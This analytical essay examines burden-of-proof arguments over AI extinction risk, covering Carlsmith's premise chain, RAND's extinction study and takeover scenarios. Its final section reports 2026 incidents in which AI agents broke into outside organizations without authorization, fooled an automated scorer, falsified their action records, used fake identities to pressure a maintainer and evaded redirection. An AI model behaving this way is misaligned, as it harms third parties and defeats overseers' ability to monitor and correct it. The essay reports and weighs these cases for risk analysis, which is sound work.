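With AI the range is far wider. Someone who counts only people alive today will get a much smaller *M* for extinction than someone who also counts every future generation. Someone who expects a ban to require permanent surveillance of computing will get a larger *F* than someone who expects only lost profits. In one version of the formula given by Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who considers a treatment's harms twice as bad as another patient does will have twice the threshold, though neither is wrong about the medicine.

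This weakens the case for any universal limit on risk. Bengio told Fortune (2025) that even a 1 percent chance of human extinction, or of something less radical such as the destruction of democracies, was "not acceptable", and he said much the same in an interview with Robert Wiblin. By the formula, a 1 percent threshold is right when missing the danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Extinction seems to warrant a ratio at least that high. It is less clear that the loss of democracy does, particularly if the measures meant to prevent it would give a government great power over its citizens.

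But for some thresholds, uncertainty about the costs makes little practical difference. If testing cost a hundred times as much as in the table, it would still be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 500. The ban's threshold is much more sensitive, since doubling the ban's cost would raise it to 20 percent.

### Taking a risk seriously without believing in it

The severity of a catastrophe doesn't make it easier to prove, though a reader of Price's slogan might conclude that it does. A doctor who orders a test for a patient with a 2 percent chance of a heart attack should still believe that the patient is probably fine.

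Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. He objects that *Nature* dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without the expertise or certainty that a dismissal requires. He says he isn't taking a side on whether the risk is real, but he asks skeptics to consider how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose a skeptic is 99 percent sure of an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and would put the risk at 10 percent if the argument turned out to be flawed. That leaves a risk of 0.1 percent, which is 10,000 times Price's aviation benchmark.

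Bengio says that, given the stakes, we should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". That standard is reasonable for the conclusion that nobody should study the risk or test for it. It would not be a good reason to believe that catastrophe is likely, and Bengio doesn't use it as one. He thinks surveys of experts are an important signal but says they can't be the only basis for policy. Price replies to the complaint that such probabilities are subjective by saying that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

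Douglas's work makes it harder to separate deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Her example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. She argues that when a slide is ambiguous, a scientist has to consider which error would be worse, because missing a tumor leads to weak regulation and seeing one that isn't there leads to needless regulation. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she extends this duty to all experts when they make empirical claims.

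She is right that scientists can't avoid such choices, but the choices can lead anyone using the formula to count the same harm twice. This happens if an AI researcher raises an estimate from 1 percent to 5 percent to be on the safe side, and a regulator then applies a low threshold because missing a danger would do so much harm. Researchers should therefore say how they treated doubtful cases and give the regulator their probability without a safety margin.

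### How far the costs can settle a dispute

A skeptic who puts the risk in the worked example at 1 in 1,000 can't oppose testing just because the risk is unproven. They would have to show that testing costs far more than its supporters claim or prevents far less. A supporter of the ban has the most to prove: that the risk is high, that the ban would work, and that testing or delay would work much less well.

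Costs alone can't settle the argument over the delay. Informed estimates might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, with some below the threshold of 1 in 400 and some above it. If nobody can narrow that range, the result depends on who has the burden of persuasion, which a cost ratio doesn't determine. The parties could narrow the range by examining how the model would help someone make a weapon, which they also need to know to estimate how much harm each response would prevent.

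## Judging the demand for a concrete mechanism of catastrophe

Skeptics who hear that AI might kill everyone often ask how. They are asking for a mechanism, a chain of causes that leads from an AI system to a catastrophe. But skeptics use the question to ask for at least four different things: a story, a causal chain with evidence for each link, a formal model, or a test that could prove the claim wrong. A proponent may therefore supply one of these when the skeptic wanted another.

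### What skeptics ask for

A story is the easiest to supply. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted one in 2023, when he complained that arguments about extinction were too vague for him to judge. Many warnings are still vague. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths that worry experts, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. Many different stories would fit either path, so describing the paths doesn't give a skeptic a specific story to judge.

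Other skeptics can picture the story but want evidence for each step. Michael Shermer makes this demand when he complains about long sequences of contingencies. Melanie Mitchell goes further and disputes a particular step. In the 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she also said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". A proponent could answer her with evidence about how AI systems acquire values, but a more vivid story wouldn't help.

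The economist Tyler Cowen asked in 2023 for a mathematical model of the risk, like those climate scientists publish. A formal model makes its author state every assumption and lets others change the inputs. Climate scientists, though, can build on measured physics and check their models against past temperatures. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with numerical estimates, lists four examples of possible AI catastrophes: disrupted transport, sabotaged power grids, new pathogens and military escalation. Nobody knows how large the losses from each would be or how much they would vary. A model with inputs this uncertain can show which assumptions affect the result most, but not whether those assumptions are true.

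In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that the only reply was usually "You can't prove it won't happen!" He does not seem to have changed his mind, since in January 2026 the firm re-released a 2023 interview about the essay, a16z Podcast's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

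### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other proponents often reply that a beginner playing a chess champion can predict that he will lose without predicting any of the champion's moves. If he could predict them, he would be as good as the champion. On this view, we shouldn't expect to know how a superintelligence would defeat us, and our failure to imagine it shouldn't reassure us.

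The beginner's prediction is reliable because chess has fixed rules and the champion has a track record. The rules establish that both players want to win, start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. The champion's rating summarizes a record of hundreds or thousands of games. A player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99 percent of the available points.

For AI, the closest thing to the rules of chess is physics and the way the world is organized, such as who controls the power stations and what a computer program can reach. Humans start with the armies, the factories and the off switches, while a new AI system starts with whatever access its developer provides. A chess champion who starts without a queen and both rooks will probably lose to a good club player, so a proponent needs to explain how the AI would acquire the resources and access it lacks.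 People also dispute whether the AI would oppose us at all.

The track record offers even less evidence. AI systems have outperformed people at many games and other tasks, but none has competed with humanity for control of the world. Proponents therefore return to the argument from other species, such as chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

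The chess comparison does work against a skeptic who insists on knowing the exact moves. Carlsmith gives another reason to resist that demand. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, as an AI system that wanted power would. Such a system could also choose a route after seeing which ones people had blocked. Showing that one route wouldn't work is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a machine that merely breaks.

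*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly points out that people could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This shows that a danger can exist before anyone understands it. But people who knew nothing of viruses had still watched smallpox spread from house to house. They also feared comets and bad air, and their ignorance of the true mechanism was no evidence that either caused disease.

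Either a mechanism or a track record can often support a claim. For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin because they could see that it worked, even though they didn't know how. There is no track record of AI catastrophes, so it is reasonable to ask people who warn of them for a mechanism. Someone who offers neither is saying only that AI may have unknown dangers, which is true of every new technology.

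### Why detail lowers the probability

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen. Terrorists are more likely to use AI to make a pathogen than to do so in 2029 with a stolen model.

Skeptics can dismiss a proponent's warning as hand-waving if it is vague and as far-fetched if it is specific. But the catastrophe depends on only some of the details in a specific scenario, and the others just make it easier to picture. In the example, the attack could happen on another date or without the theft, but not if AI were no help in making the pathogen. A skeptic who attacks the date has therefore not answered the argument.

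Carlsmith's argument has six premises and very little decoration. He considers only AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied:

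0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a dozen reviewers for comments, and most gave their own figures. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*; the researcher Ben Garfinkel; and David Thorstad, who later argued against the singularity hypothesis.

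| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
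| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The probability of catastrophe Kokotajlo gets by multiplying the probabilities of the premises is about two million times Thorstad's, yet they nearly agree on premise 1, that advanced AI is coming. Most of the gap comes from premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, and premise 5, that people would fail to regain control. Without the chain of premises, they might have spent their time arguing about premise 1. Helping people find where they disagree is the best reason for skeptics to ask for a chain and for proponents to provide one.

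The final number is much less useful. Carlsmith called it "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent without changing the premises. Small changes in the inputs have a large effect. Raising each of his original figures by ten percentage points (and the last to 100 percent) gives about 13 percent, while lowering each by ten points gives under 2 percent. The calculation also covers only AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out misuse by terrorists and other people.

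People can at least investigate the premises separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a list of narrower claims. One is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are being trained or used. Researchers can test a claim like that on existing models, which they can't do with "AI will disempower humanity".

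### Objections to multiplying

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to it. He uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Multiplying is correct if each figure takes the earlier stages into account, so Yudkowsky's objections concern how people choose the figures.

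He thinks people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. A Trump who had won the first four contests would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver assessed in 2015. Similarly, to estimate premise 5 we have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already escaped control badly enough to do perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. The people in that world have failed at safety at least once, so someone who pictures today's companies and governments may overestimate the chances of recovery. But the damage might also frighten governments into acting, in which case the same person may underestimate those chances.

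People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so splitting a claim into more stages tends to lower the overall estimate. If someone never gives any stage more than 80 percent, their estimate for the whole claim can't exceed 26 percent with six stages or 7 percent with 12.

Another objection is that a list of stages may leave out other routes to the same result. Ben Levinstein, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, wanted more attention paid to the possibility that people would voluntarily give AI systems power. Nate Soares, whose own estimate was above 77 percent, goes much further. According to EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, he thinks of the risk in terms of several conditions, any of which could cause a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's six conditions must all hold.

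Listing routes can also mislead. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total of about 40 percent. If the right figure for each is 0.5 percent, the total is about 5 percent. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation explicitly, and may just call the case "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

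A simple check on both errors is to estimate the final outcome directly as well, and then explain any difference between that estimate and the product of the stages. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiplying stages, gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, although his figures for the stages multiply to 44 percent. A skeptic could fairly ask him which premise he had set too low or which routes account for the other 21 points.

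### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study that took the skeptics' question literally. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human being and asked only whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

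They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People are too dispersed, and the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- A pandemic was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
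- Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to conceal what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to.

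The published report was less reassuring than the starting hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the authors called the heat-trapping gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and said they couldn't rule out the pandemic. They also warned that an adversary might combine methods. But they were unclear on what AI would contribute to releasing the gases. That leaves a gap, because a route people could follow without AI is evidence about AI only if AI makes it easier or more likely.

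The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that studies such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The organization asked why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods chosen by much less intelligent people. It also argued that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of them, about 0.01 percent. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

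The Dutch example supports the argument less than intended, because the bombers belonged to a state whose army had already invaded. An AI would need something that made its threats equally credible. One commenter complained that the reply should have included a concrete example of a strategy, and that switching from extinction to loss of control unfairly changed what had to be proved. Both complaints are reasonable, but the switch exposes a limit of RAND's study. The team assumed that an AI would have to hide its chemical plants from people who could shut them down, but after a loss of control there might be nobody able to do so.

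RAND's first requirement is also open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mainly argues that a catastrophe requires no hostility or explicit intention to harm. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require them either, since the AI systems he describes seek power to achieve some other goal. RAND makes a good case that nobody would exterminate the whole species by accident using one of the three methods it studied. But it says much less about a permanent loss of control, which many proponents fear as much as extinction.

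Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. That argument is about what people would lose if the alarm were false, and finding ten more routes to extinction would not make it any stronger or weaker.

### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known attempt to describe an AI catastrophe from start to finish. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, until its systems are far too advanced for its staff to check. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, the AI systems win the government's trust and build an economy run by robots, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control.

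*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from the same year, describes humanity slowly losing its influence over the economy, politics and culture, without a villain or a decisive moment. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less and respond to them less, and any that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. One of the paper's authors compares the two routes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, and thinks it more likely than not that one of them will end in humanity's disempowerment and extinction.

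Critics of sudden takeover can dispute several steps in the scenario. Thorstad's reasons for doubting rapid self-improvement apply directly to the company's research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a shared deception for a long time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records one speaker's argument that AI would still depend on human infrastructure when it became superintelligent, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

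*AI 2027* answers that speaker by describing AI systems that build their robots before they kill anyone. The skeptic then has to argue that robots couldn't take over the power stations and chip factories so soon, which makes the disagreement more precise. The speaker's argument also doesn't address gradual loss of influence, since people could lose control of an AI economy while still maintaining its machines.

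The weakest part of the gradual account is its claim that people would lose influence permanently. People who noticed they were losing influence could vote for limits on AI while their votes still counted, and people have taken power back from entrenched institutions before. The paper's defenders can reply that those institutions needed people's labor, which ordinary people could withhold. This is a serious argument, but it depends on AI replacing nearly all valuable work, including that of soldiers and police.

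The two accounts also differ in how easily events could prove them wrong. *AI 2027* makes dated predictions, so readers can check its early stages soon, although a missed date wouldn't refute the mechanism. Supporters of gradual disempowerment could treat every new use of AI as confirmation. To avoid this, they should choose measures in advance, such as the share of national income that goes to workers, or how often officials overrule AI recommendations.

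### Whether anything could prove the claim wrong

Andreessen's complaint is fair against some proponents. Yampolskiy writes that there is an "infinite number of pathways" to dangerous AI, and criticizes skeptics who find a weakness in one of them and stop worrying. He is right that the other pathways remain, but a proponent who answers every refutation with a new pathway is making a claim that no evidence can count against. The Existential Risk Observatory comes close to admitting this when it calls its scenario speculative and says that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

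Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims "falsified or confirmed". But 2070 is too late to help anyone who has to decide now. Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe wouldn't refute his original estimate either, because a 5 percent risk leaves a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe.

The separate premises make better tests. Suppose developers kept building more capable systems that could plan, gave them many chances to gain power in unintended ways, and found that the systems never took one. Premise 3 would become much less likely. Experiments and incidents up to 2026 provide some evidence about that premise. Both sides should agree beforehand on how a result will count, because some worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a finding of dangerous abilities would reassure them.

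Skeptics should face the same question. In his essay, Andreessen describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He should say what would show that an AI system was no longer under its owner's control. A reader of the Observatory's reply suggests asking skeptics for the largest number of people an AI could kill. Zero would be a very strong claim, and a skeptic who gives a larger number has started to think about mechanisms. RAND's hypothesis is a good model because RAND stated it in a form that could be proved wrong, then reported that it might be wrong.

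### When a mechanism requires an answer

A proponent has met the burden of production, and skeptics owe a specific reply, if the mechanism satisfies five conditions:

1. It names the outcome, whether that is mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control, and who or what would bring it about.
2. It states what the AI system would need, including abilities, access to equipment and help from people.
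3. It explains why people wouldn't notice and stop it in time.
4. It has evidence for at least some of the disputed links, from outside the story.
5. It identifies something people could observe before the catastrophe that would make it less likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer useful material for the second, third and fifth conditions. They say the severity of each route depends on factors such as a system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, the safeguards around it, and society's ability to recover. They also look for intermediate quantities that researchers can measure.

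Proponents don't have to supply a date, the exact steps or a formal model. Nor should anyone demand working instructions for a weapon, because publishing them would be dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave such instructions out. If an argument depends on them, a proponent can show them to a regulator in private.

The two broad paths in the Axios article don't meet the second condition. RAND's scenario involving heat-trapping gases is specific about the physics but not about what AI would add. Anyone who accepts that there is some evidence for the disputed premises of Carlsmith's argument has to answer it, and his reviewers showed how by giving a figure for each premise and their reasons. Skeptics sometimes give specific answers to arguments about misuse too. One argument in *Why They Disagree* is that language models add little to ordinary sources of information about biological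 weapons, that building such a weapon takes practical expertise AI can't supply, and that capable groups avoid these weapons anyway. A proponent can test the first two claims by measuring how much a model helps people who lack that expertise.

American nuclear regulators similarly expect specific objections to a reactor before they grant a hearing. But a mechanism that deserves a hearing may still be improbable, and a proponent who wants a ban would also have to show which steps in the mechanism the ban would prevent.

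## Checking the demand against experiments and incidents up to 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The same month, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organizations since April. Proponents who had relied on scenarios could now cite real events. These events are relevant to four steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe: AI systems have dangerous abilities, they do things nobody authorized, they evade correction, and the resulting harm is catastrophic. There is good evidence for parts of the first three steps and little for the last.

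### Dangerous abilities

The best evidence of dangerous ability concerns hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while working on hacking challenges called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

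People can use the same ability on purpose. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a September 2025 case in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets worldwide and broke into a few.

Some of the break-ins took little skill, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that an incident on this scale costs millions of dollars, and that governments could already hack companies en masse with human staff. Her points weaken the argument about misuse, at least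 until costs fall. They weaken the argument about loss of control less, because the companies running so many agents can afford to do so.

Skeptics have better evidence on biology. In a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices, 5.2 percent of those with AI help succeeded on the main measure, against 6.6 percent of those without it, or four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. The result supports the skeptics' argument that AI can't supply practical expertise, and it is evidence against the claim that the mid-2025 models used in the trial could turn amateurs into competent virologists. But with so few successes, the figures are compatible with AI help nearly tripling a novice's chances or cutting them by about three-quarters. Nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

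### Unsanctioned actions

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. AISI found its incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to its *Incident Report*. These two investigations and METR's at OpenAI each also found conditions that made the behavior more likely.

| Investigation | What it covered | What agents did without authorization | Conditions that contributed |
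|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Filters off; many tasks impossible |
| AISI | 122 runs of one challenge, with seven models | 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 runs | Filters off; internet access on; some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Anthropic | 141,006 runs | Six runs broke into three organizations | Filters off; models told that they had no internet access when they did |

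These figures don't give a common rate. Anthropic found about one bad run in 23,500, but METR mostly read transcripts of agents that had used the unauthorized message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. In AISI's tests, the rate varied widely by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

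Skeptics mostly accept that these events happened and blame the companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in July that "AIs aren't going rogue". In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, he argues that OpenAI built these systems to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was the company's sloppiness. Khlaaf told PBS that OpenAI had given its agents hacking skills, an impossible task and a badly secured environment, then failed to monitor them. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls talk of autonomy and intent "a convenient framing" that lets the company avoid responsibility. The security company Recorded Future reached a similar verdict in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Even Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure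 of the models' alignment.

Poor security gave the agents the opportunity, but it doesn't fully explain why they took it. METR read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task, and found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in anyway. AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. In Anthropic's tests, the older Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, whereas a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference suggests that a model's training matters as well as the test environment.

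Newport also wrote a month before METR published, when the usual explanation was that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. No one had told them to fool the scorer, although that aim served their assigned goal of scoring well.

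Neither explanation requires hostile machines, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't either. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's systems while trying to pass a test, which somewhat supports his premise that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways. The incident is weaker support for his premise that safe systems are much harder to build, because a company's neglect of the basics tells us little about how hard the task is. But three organizations with strong reasons to be careful all made serious mistakes within a few months, so it would be unwise to assume that developers will get the basics right.

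If bad security fully explained such incidents, they should become rare as companies fix it. The record since July is too unclear to show whether they have become rarer. In October OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

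Incident counts vary widely. METR had documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A security vendor's list had 59 by October 30. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, up from a peak of 10.5 a day in March. These organizations must be counting very different things, and any count will rise as more people use agents and report problems. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 percent of the 59 cases on the vendor's list. For most of those cases, outsiders can't tell whether the setup or the model was at fault.

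### Evading correction

People can correct an AI system only if they know what it is doing. In at least 20 percent of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and in about 7 percent they falsified some of it. The falsifications METR found were all small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators, and the scorer didn't perform the check the agents were trying to defeat.

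The worst case AISI reported did involve deceiving people. An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. When people challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

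In October, agents run by the company Trajectory Labs attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account based on BleepingComputer's reporting, says about 40 agents were involved. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognized the substitution and returned to the real one. When direct access was blocked, they looked for other routes. The agents had an impossible task and repeated orders never to stop, so their operators had asked for this persistence. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

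None of these cases shows an AI system successfully resisting an attempt to turn it off. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In November, Stuart Russell told a conference that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That description is fair for the period before OpenAI noticed, since the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11–13 and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity in its own systems until July 19. OpenAI then deactivated the main model involved. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of its security alert. In both cases, the failure was temporary and happened mainly because the organization didn't notice the problem sooner.

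Other cases look even less like a machine defying people. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort the task had failed. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the agent did this because of safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

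METR's findings need some caution too. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on site and couldn't run the main model themselves. They also had to rely on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its reports were deceptive. Khlaaf told PBS that METR lacked the system logs and should have said that the evidence was insufficient. Her criticism seems too strong about what happened, since METR had messages and transcripts recording the agents' actions, and OpenAI published its own account. It is better supported about why it happened, because METR didn't examine how the behavior arose in training. Khlaaf wants investigators to see the training data and what the company rewarded.

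### Harm on a catastrophic scale

None of the three investigations reports a death or an injury. In the most serious incident Anthropic found, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In four years of widespread use, no AI system has caused a mass-casualty incident, either on its own or when used by a terrorist.

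This clean record is some evidence that the risk has been low. If the chance of such an incident had been 20 percent a year, the probability of four years without one would have been about 41 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 96 percent. The record therefore favors the lower figure by a little over two to one. It is much weaker evidence against people who expect catastrophe only from systems stronger than today's, because they would also have predicted four years without an incident.

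Proponents extrapolate from the present evidence to catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had in mind a route to takeover in which agents hide inside an AI company, corrupt the systems meant to detect them, and gain influence as the company hands over more of its work. Khlaaf rejects the claim, arguing that a nuclear reaction can also get out of control, as it did at Chernobyl, and nobody concludes that the reactor was intelligent.

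Her comparison is a better reply to the claim about intent than to the claim about danger, since Chernobyl was a disaster. But Cotra's percentage has no clear scale. The agents in July had no destructive goal and no control over weapons or power supplies. They hid little from people and depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. By the four requirements in RAND's study of extinction, they were far from threatening the species. They might have been closer to causing a lasting loss of control, but nobody knows how to measure how close.

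On this evidence, proponents have met the burden of production for the limited claim that AI agents can attack outsiders without authorization and sometimes hide what they are doing. Anyone who disputes that claim must now give a specific reply. The argument from negligence is one, and proponents can test it by checking whether the behavior continues when developers take proper precautions. Proponents haven't met the burden for the claim that today's agents could cause mass death or take permanent control. For stronger systems, the incidents add evidence for two links of the argument, but the link from a breach to a catastrophe remains about as speculative as before.

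### Whether either side moved its standards

At least one group of skeptics said in advance what would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median skeptic would have put the risk at 1 percent if METR or a similar group found that models could survive and spread on their own. METR didn't reach that conclusion in its August report, so by their own test these skeptics needn't raise their estimate to 1 percent yet. Newport and Khlaaf named no result that would persuade them, though Khlaaf's list of missing evidence is a first step toward naming one.

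The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* accuses skeptics of shifting their standards. The blogger recalls people saying that AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" raise billions of dollars for computing and "magically" make models a thousand times larger. Companies then raised the money by ordinary means. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also criticizes people who dismiss the Hugging Face breach.

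The charge is fair only if the same person keeps adding conditions. Someone can accept one step and still have good reason to doubt the next, but their estimate of the risk should rise when a step they doubted happens. Suppose a skeptic thinks that five things must all happen before a catastrophe and gives each a 50 percent chance, which puts the chance of all five at about 3 percent. If two of them happen, the estimate should rise to about 12 percent. A skeptic who still says 3 percent needs to explain which of the other three has become less likely.

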